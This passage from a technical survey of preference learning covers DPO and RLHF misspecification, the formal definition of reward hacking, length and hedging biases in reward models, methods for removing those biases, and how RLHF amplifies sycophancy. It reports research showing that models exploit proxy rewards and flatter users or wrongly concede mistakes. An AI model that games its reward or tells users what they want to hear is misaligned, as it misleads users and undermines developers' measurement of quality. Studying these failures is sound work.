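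The set of available policies therefore also defines a class of rewards. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only a small part of all possible rewards. In the example with P, Q and R, the policy has one parameter θ and produces the responses in the proportions e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. Its implicit rewards have the form (t, −t, 0), with t = βθ. If nearly all comparisons are between P and R and β = 1, DPO gives P, Q and R probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%. The average true reward falls from 2 under the uniform starting policy to 1.85.

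*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes a variant, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty confines the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the policy RLHF finds near the reference policy. The offsets can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. In one test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The starting model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. The test does not establish that correcting the misspecification caused this large gain, because the offsets also change how strongly the model fits each preference pair.

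### RLHF against DPO

Shi and colleagues compare two-stage RLHF with DPO under unlimited data and perfect optimisation, judging each by its true reward minus the KL penalty. The outcome depends on whether the reward class contains r* and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy:

| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains r\*** | Both methods reach the optimum | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse |
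| **Reward class does not** | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may do worse | Either may win; they tie if the reward class equals the set of implicit rewards |

One construction produces both of the unequal cases. Two responses have the same positive reward r and a third has reward 0, but the third's features lie halfway between those of the other two. Any linear reward therefore gives the third response the average of the other two scores, so raising one good response above it lowers the other below it by the same amount. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best linear fit scores all three equally. A two-stage learner with linear rewards then returns the reference policy unchanged, however large r is. DPO with an unrestricted policy class reaches the optimum from the same labels.

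If the policy has the limited features instead and the reward model is unrestricted, DPO stays at the uniform reference policy for the same reason as before. RLHF learns the correct reward, and when β is less than r/3 it can do better by shifting probability towards one of the good responses. No policy in the class can favour both good responses at once, but favouring either one makes the bad response less likely.

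Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the loss when a linear reward class is too small. If the closest reward in the class is within ε of the true reward everywhere, their bound for RLHF includes a term of 2ε that no amount of data reduces. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, that term alone allows a loss of 0.2. For DPO, the corresponding term is at most a constant times β·KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π_θ* is the best policy in the class and π* is the optimum of the penalised objective. Nika and colleagues propose shrinking this term by lowering β as the data grow, provided the divergence stays bounded, which is a demanding condition. An identity in Shi and colleagues' paper shows that β times the divergence is exactly the amount by which π_θ* falls short of π* on that objective, so the term can vanish only if the policy class comes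 close to the optimum as β falls.

Reward models, like InstructGPT's, are seldom larger than the policies they train, so a policy may have an implicit reward that the reward model cannot express. For cases where the reward and policy classes are also both too small for the task, Shi and colleagues construct one problem in which RLHF performs better and another in which DPO does. A developer therefore cannot choose between the methods based on model size alone.

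Shi and colleagues also give a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker of the two, despite its size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose the first token before the rest exists, and the ideal probability of that token depends on an average of exp(r*/β) over every possible continuation. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In a two-token problem where the first token's reward depends on only k of d features, they show that the reward model's error can fall to about √(k·log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With k = 10, d = 4,000 and n = 10,000, these expressions are about 0.09 and 0.4, ignoring constants. This supports two-stage RLHF when data are limited, though d/n becomes the smaller expression once n is large enough.

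Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing harmlessness model standing in for the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with the weak policy and online DPO did better with the weak reward model. A gap between the methods also appeared when both models were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. The models are small by current standards, but because the true reward was known, they could measure which method actually did better.

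Online DPO can beat both offline methods when the reward and policy classes are equally inadequate, because it trains on fresh pairs from the current policy. Shi and colleagues derive that what matters for the final policy is the squared error in reward differences on pairs drawn from the policy that the reward produces. Maximum likelihood instead weights pairs by how often they appear in the training data, and gives less weight to pairs with large reward gaps, whose labels carry little information. Fresh pairs correct the mismatch in frequency but do not enlarge the policy class, so online DPO can still fall short of RLHF when only that class is too small.

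*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) disputes even the case in which both classes are adequate. It starts from the fact that RLHF's optimal policy adds Δr/β to the reference policy's log-odds of giving the better response, where Δr is the difference in true reward. If the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, the optimal policy will favour it too. For example, if the reference policy gives the worse response ten times as often as the better one and Δr is 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 still gives the worse response 3.7 times as often. At β = 0.1, it gives the better response about 2,200 times as often.

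Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if no pair in the data shows such a reversal. This is hard to reconcile with the proof by Shi and colleagues, which holds without any condition on the reference policy. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, the DPO loss is lowest where the log-odds have moved by exactly Δr/β, which is also the RLHF optimum, whichever response it favours. The condition seems to identify when this shared optimum goes against the annotators' preferences. That is still useful to know, because the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference policy and can fall a long way before the order of two responses changes. A developer who sees the loss falling might wrongly assume that the model prefers the better responses.

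### Two worlds that produce the same labels

More data also cannot help if two opposite true rewards would lead annotators to make the same choices. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) uses two possible worlds to derive a lower bound for learning from biased feedback. The worlds' rewards differ only on a fraction α of prompts, called hard prompts. Annotators favour one response with probability ½ + ε on hard prompts and choose either response with equal probability on the rest. Let γ be the average reward lost by using the policy that suits the other world.

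A learner has to work out which world it is in, and only labels on hard prompts are informative. Of n comparisons, about αn concern such prompts. Each contributes at most κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε) to the KL divergence between the labels of the two worlds. A standard inequality turns this into a minimum probability of guessing wrongly, so in at least one of the worlds every learner loses on average at least

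(γ/4)·exp(−nακ).

If 1% of prompts are hard and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.081. The bound is then 0.11γ after 1,000 comparisons and less than 0.0001γ after 10,000. It shrinks exponentially toward zero as data accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the hard prompts. The learner requests labels only for those and follows the majority, which is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²) after T labels. In the same example, 230 labels reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. The learner must look through about 23,000 prompts to find 230 hard ones, but annotators label only those 230. If the oracle flags only half of the hard prompts, the learner must look through twice as many.

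The paper's definitions imply a stronger barrier than its theorem. For example, hard prompts on a specialised medical subject might each have a confident answer and a cautious one. In one world, the confident answer is better and annotators choose it 60% of the time. In the other, the cautious answer is better but annotators choose it only 40% of the time. Annotators therefore pick the confident answer 60% of the time in both worlds, so the labels are statistically identical. If the two worlds' rewards are also mirror images of each other, every learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however large the sample.

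Under these definitions, flagging a prompt is not enough, because a majority for the confident answer is equally likely in both worlds. The proof for the oracle assumes that the majority differs between the worlds, meaning that annotators lean towards the better answer in each. Under that assumption, the problem is just a shortage of labels on rare prompts. To remove the stronger barrier, the developer must also know which way the annotators are biased, or send the flagged prompts to people whose judgement is reliable. If medical specialists choose the better answer 60% of the time in either world, their 230 labels are enough.

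### When a wrong proxy is safe to optimise

Some error in the proxy is unavoidable, so developers want to know which errors are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict standard. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher average proxy reward but a lower average true reward than another. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and moving to a policy in the set with more proxy reward can never reduce true reward.

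Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either be trivial, giving every policy the same value, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy can rank every individual response correctly and still fail this test. Suppose the responses (3, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2) have true rewards of 3, 0 and 2, and a proxy scores them 3, 0 and 1, which is the same order. A policy that always gives (2, 2) has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives each of the other two half the time has a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

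A policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. The proof requires only that the set of policies contain every small variation around at least one policy. This remains true when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, so the result still holds.

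Restricting the policies to a finite set does allow useful proxies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains policies that behave differently, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Suppose the only options are always giving (3, 0), always giving (0, 10) or always giving (2, 2). A proxy that scores these 3, 0 and 0 treats the last two as equal, but it never reverses the true order of any two options. In another of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over these fixed plans, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth 2.

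*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its proxy reward is unhackable when the set of policies is restricted to two, the learned policy and the reference policy. This guarantees only that the policy with the higher proxy reward does not have the lower true reward.

The theorem as stated also does not cover real language models. They have far fewer parameters than possible responses, so the set of policies they can represent has no volume within the space of all distributions over responses. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets without volume allow unhackable proxies and others do not. This offers little reassurance for a large model, since a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order.

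A more serious limitation is that the definition ignores which policies training is likely to reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a complex behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward is unlikely to arise during training, and that its existence alone does no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy with them in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

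As β falls, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem follows a single path of policies away from π_ref. True reward rises along this path as long as it is positively correlated with the proxy under the current policy. The proxy with scores of 3, 0 and 1 ranks the responses correctly, so the correlation can never become negative. Starting from equal probabilities, the average true reward rises from 1.67 to 2.76 at β = 1 and approaches 3 as β goes to zero. The proxy learned from annotators who like length, with scores of 3, 5 and 3, is negatively correlated with true reward from the start, so the average true reward falls to 0.53 at β = 1 and approaches 0 as β goes to zero. Both proxies are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies.

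## Response length as a stand-in for quality, and attempts to remove it

Researchers have studied length more than any other spurious feature, partly because it is easy to measure. Early RLHF experiments on text produced models that wrote longer answers, but most researchers dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer answers accounted for most of the reward gained on two of three datasets, and traced the problem to the reward model.

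### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as better. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs written by a language model that was given different instructions for each response, for example to make one unhelpful.

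To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, researchers sorted responses from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. If training had improved answers of every length, rewards would have risen within the bins. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. Few WebGPT and Stack responses from before training shared a bin with responses from after it, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. Gains within bins then accounted for 15% of the total reward increase on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

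| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are how often simulated annotators (language models prompted to judge like people) preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model. The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. This reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement without measuring content.

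The simulated annotators may themselves favour length, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than training on the length-only reward, but they won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered the win rates, to 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. If so, training on length alone made the answers somewhat better.

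Changes to PPO did not solve the problem. On WebGPT, tripling the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12, rescaling the rewards or discarding very long outputs kept responses to 120–128 tokens, which was still longer than at the start of training. An explicit length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack.

Singhal and colleagues therefore blame the reward models. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference labels favour length much less strongly, with the longer response preferred in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. On most pairs, the reward model's scores for the two responses stayed nearly equal throughout training. When it scored one response much higher, that response was usually the longer one, including in most of the cases where the label favoured the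 other response. The researchers conclude that the reward model learns about length from a small set of easy examples and learns little from the rest.

Even the slight preference for longer responses in the WebGPT labels would matter under strong optimisation. A reward model that learned only that the longer response wins 55.7% of the time would score it about 0.23 higher than the shorter one. At β = 0.04, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem would then multiply the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 300.

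One attempt balanced the data by discarding pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at each difference in length. The results were mixed. On Stack, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers (148 tokens) than the starting model and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell to 0.62, so the imbalance between long and short winners cannot be the whole cause.

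### High test accuracy and poor policies

Singhal and colleagues could not observe the true reward, so they could not say how much harm the extra length did. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulated robots, whose true reward is a known formula. They generated 52,326 comparisons from that formula, fitted a neural network to them, and trained policies using the network as the reward.

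| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the optimiser did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the head, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm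 folded up and spun. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds.

Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. When the preference labels included one realistic kind of random noise, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. Hiding information from the reward model also hurt performance. In a version of the feeding task where a learned reward achieved 97% success, hiding the food from the reward model reduced this to 4%. A policy with the same limited view reached 99% when trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the training data, estimated by a second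 network. The policies got worse, because training could exploit errors in the penalty too.

### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder.

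The test of length used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a longer rewrite of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or long.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Verbose correct answer preferred | Verbose, after correction |
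|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old model rewards length so strongly that it appears good at maths when the correct answer is long. The four newer models favour short answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A user might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct answers, but not a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

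The direction of the bias also depends on the responses in the test. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, the scores from the same four models still rise with response length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer responses can be more complete.

Reward models penalize expressions of doubt more than they should. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer made the reward models prefer it to a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged one at most 10% of the time on each of four benchmarks.

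Accuracy on multiple-choice questions varies with the answer's position. On maths questions, the standard deviation in accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was at most 5.3 points for the newer models.

To study style preferences, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The measure doesn't control for quality, so they may favour this text partly because Qwen2.5 writes better answers.

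### Subtracting the length component

Researchers can't delete length from a text the way Tien and colleagues could delete joint speed from the reward model's input, so corrections for language models have to act on the scores or on the model's internal representation.

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Zeyu Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a smooth curve to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtracts that average from each response's score. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains two output layers on the same network, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning.

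Subtracting the average reward at each length correctly removes length bias only if true quality is unrelated to length in the data. Suppose the learned reward is q + 0.5ℓ, where quality q and length ℓ are standardised and have a linear relationship with correlation ρ. The average reward at length ℓ is then (0.5 + ρ)ℓ, and subtracting it leaves q − ρℓ. If better answers tend to be longer, ρ is positive and the corrected reward penalises length, which could produce the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in newer models.

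The relation between length and reward must also be the same for every prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses, of 100 and 200 words, that both score 1, and a harder prompt has two, of 400 and 500 words, that both score 4. Neither prompt shows a length bias, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.9 per 100 words, and subtracting it makes the shorter response score higher on each prompt.

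Fein and colleagues found this problem in practice when they used the reward models for best-of-64 selection, which samples 64 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The calibration curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, the average strength was 0.10 before the correction and 0.12 after it, and the correlation became negative for all four newer models. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, and by 3.6 percentage points for the AllenAI model.

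### Invariant scores and recovered latent variables

A more ambitious approach requires a response's score to stay the same when a spurious attribute changes and everything else is held fixed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this counterfactual invariance. Checking it directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute, but it is very hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else.

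Wang and colleagues require only that the reward be statistically independent of the attribute, a condition that is weaker than invariance and follows from it under their causal assumptions. For length, they sort the responses into bins during training, measure how much the distribution of rewards differs between each pair of bins, and add these differences to the usual loss. On synthetic and real data, they report less length bias and less bias towards agreement, particular concepts and demographic groups.

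Independence from length is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. A reward that favours long answers to half the prompts and short answers to the other half can have the same distribution in every length bin. The penalty also does harm when the causal assumptions fail. If long answers are better on average, a correct reward would differ between bins, and the penalty would push the model away from it.

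Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the legitimate part of a response can be recovered under certain conditions. They assume that an invertible function generates each text from hidden variables. The spurious variables depend on a measured attribute S, such as length, and the bias-free variables are independent of S. The main condition is that S influences the spurious variables enough that every event involving them has different probabilities under at least two values of S.

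The proof starts with a learned representation whose distribution is the same for every value of S. If the representation contained information about the spurious variables, it would define an event that involves them but has the same probability at every S. The condition rules out such events. The representation therefore contains only bias-free information, so a reward model trained on it cannot respond to S. Ng and colleagues also show that the representation can contain all of the bias-free information.

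The theorem guarantees less than the term "bias-free" suggests, because the term here means only "independent of S". When S is length, and if thorough answers are usually longer, thoroughness depends on S and the method discards it. The theorem also describes exact recovery, which the practical method only approximates with a neural network.

A second theorem uses several annotators instead of measuring S. It assumes that each annotator's reward is linear in a subset of the hidden variables, and it shows how to recover the variables that all annotators share. These are the bias-free variables if every annotator cares about all of the bias-free variables and no spurious variable influences everyone. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor shared by all annotators would be indistinguishable from a real one. So if everyone likes long answers, the method keeps length as part of quality.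 Their experiments show less reliance on spurious features but test only the version in which S is known.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also avoid naming the spurious attribute in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. An additional output layer is trained to predict the annotators' preferences from the other part, while the rest of the network is trained to make this impossible. The paper reports more accurate reward models and better policies in maths and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and agreement.

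But this procedure still trains on the preference labels. If length helps predict them, training favors moving length from the discarded part into the part that determines the reward. The procedure can filter out features that do not help predict the labels, but it cannot identify which of the predictive features are spurious.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training, by editing its activations (the internal numbers from which it calculates the score). For length, they run the model on verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers, average the final-layer activations of each group, and take the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p. For any new response with activations h, they replace h with

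h − α(p·h)p,

and calculate the reward from the result. With α = 1 this removes everything along p. If the last step of the reward model is linear, with weights w, the reward falls by (p·h)(w·p). The correction is therefore still a subtraction, but what it subtracts depends on how the model represents the particular response and not just on its word count.

No theorem guarantees that the method works. It works if the bias lies mostly along one direction and that direction carries little useful information. Fein and colleagues tested the first condition by training a classifier to tell long responses from short ones using the activations. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 before they removed one direction and between 0.51 and 0.77 afterward, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smallest Skywork model retained the most information about length, which suggests that it represents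 length in several directions.

On the maths test, the correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, but it barely helped Skywork-Llama-8B. It lowered DeBERTa's accuracy to roughly chance, which is in a sense an improvement because that model's high score had come from length. For hedged answers, the average penalty of 22.6 points almost disappeared. The length correction reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

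The correction also did better than the calibration curve in best-of-64 selection. Average accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any newer model. For open-ended prompts, the researchers fitted new directions and used a judge that adjusts for length. The judge preferred the newly selected responses to the original ones for four reward models, but preferred them only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model.

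The method did not work well on style or agreement with the user. The direction for agreement also carries useful information, so removing it reduced agreement with users who were right.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest objection to all of these corrections in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on *One Bias After Another*. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one spurious feature from the reward often moves the policy towards others that correlate with it. The usual tests cannot detect this because they score a fixed set of responses, while the harm appears in responses the newly trained policy writes.

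The mechanism follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose that the features of the reference policy's responses follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the setting Lamparth and colleagues use in their proof, and that the proxy reward is a weighted sum of those features. If a developer removes a weight of w on length, the average of any other feature j changes by

−(w/β)·Cov(feature j, length),

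where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses. Let w equal β and let every feature have a standard deviation of 1. If confident answers tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.3, the correction shortens responses by one standard deviation and raises confidence by 0.3. The weight on confidence has not changed. If accurate answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.2, accuracy falls by 0.2. With a reference policy whose correlations have the opposite signs, the same correction would lower confidence and raise accuracy.

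Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by what happens to the true reward and to the other spurious features:

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can reliably separate success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The proof keeps the test set, both rewards, the correction and β the same, and constructs four reference policies, one for each outcome. The result relies on the test responses coming from somewhere other than the reference policy, as they do in standard reward-model benchmarks.

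Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from the reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

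This is good evidence that a length penalty can make a model worse in ways that measuring length would not reveal. It is weaker evidence that the policy exploited confidence instead of length. Shorter answers have less room for both hedges and facts, so confidence could rise and accuracy fall simply because the answers are shorter. The definition of substitution covers both cases. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's length bias, and this reward model already undervalued long correct answers in the maths test.

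Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning. Counting their own new tests, they found that the true reward fell in at least one setting for five of the works. Another twelve measured an improvement in the trained policy's responses but did not report enough about other spurious features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. Shorter responses are also more likely to agree with the user. In 14,375 responses to posts about personal conflicts, those that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, though the GRPO experiment found no significant change in agreement.

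### Tests on the trained policy and rewards built from rubrics

The objection doesn't rule out corrections that work, but developers need to test them differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and every relevant spurious feature in the policy's responses before and after the correction. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short period of reinforcement learning with at least two reference policies, and reporting length, confidence and agreement each time. Such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. It also needs a good estimate of the true reward, which is available for maths and factual questions but not for tact or clarity.

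Correcting several features at once does not remove the need for these tests. The identifiability theorems do not remove it either, because they rest on assumptions that preference data cannot confirm, such as Ng and colleagues' condition that no spurious factor influences every annotator.

Another approach is to build the reward from features that people can read. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and turned it into a rubric of 329 items. Each item describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. A language model scores responses on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers estimated starting weights for 89 items from a language model's rankings of responses, then changed some by hand.

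Rubric-based rewards address biased labels by restricting what the reward model can learn. A standard reward model can fit any pattern in the labels, but a rubric with no item for a spurious feature cannot reward that feature directly. In an experiment with gender-biased preference labels, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rubric-based rewards reproduced much less of it. A developer can also see an unwanted incentive in the rubric's weights and reverse it, as Gaebler and colleagues did for agreement with the user.

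The restriction does not fully prevent substitution. If annotators like length and the rubric leaves it out, fitting the reward to the annotators' choices can give some of the weight length would have had to items that correlate with it, such as thoroughness. Changing a weight can also move correlated behaviours. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for fulfilling requests, responses became more helpful but also more harmful, whereas changing the weights on political argument had little effect on harmfulness. They included many items beyond those they planned to adjust because changing one weight could otherwise shift unmeasured behaviour in uncontrolled ways.

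The scores also come from a language model, which may favour long or confident answers. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation can exploit such rubric rewards. They optimised fairly gently in their own experiments, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set of candidates for each prompt, so their results do not show how reliable the rubric would be under prolonged reinforcement learning.

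## Agreement with the user, from biased labels to the GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

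Agreement is harder to correct than length, because a model should agree with users who are right. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when RLHF increases agreement with users who are wrong. They trace the effect from annotators' choices through the reward to the policy.

### How training changes the rate of a behaviour

Let g(x, y) be any bounded measure of a behaviour. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem gives each response the weight w = exp(r̂(x, y)/β). After training, the average of g is therefore E_ref[g·w]/Z, where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses and Z = E_ref[w]. Subtracting the average before training gives

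E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z.

Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward across the reference policy's responses. This holds for any β and any reward.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, let p be its rate under the reference policy, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of responses with and without it. The rate changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, which multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀.

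Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's false belief, and that the proxy reward is 1 for answers that agree and 0 for answers that correct the user. At β = 0.5, m₁ is e², or about 7.4, and m₀ is 1. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the share of answers that agree rises from 20% to about 65%.

| β | Agreement after training, from 20% | Agreement after training, from 1% |
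|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.5% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost never agrees with a false belief, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. The last column shows that their conclusion holds only while optimisation is fairly weak.

When β is large, w is close to 1 + r̂/β and the change is approximately p(1 − p)Δ/β, where Δ is the mean reward gap, the average proxy reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. In the example, the approximation gives 23.2% at β = 5, which is nearly exact, but only 52% at β = 0.5. Under weak optimisation, the sign of Δ alone determines whether agreement rises or falls.

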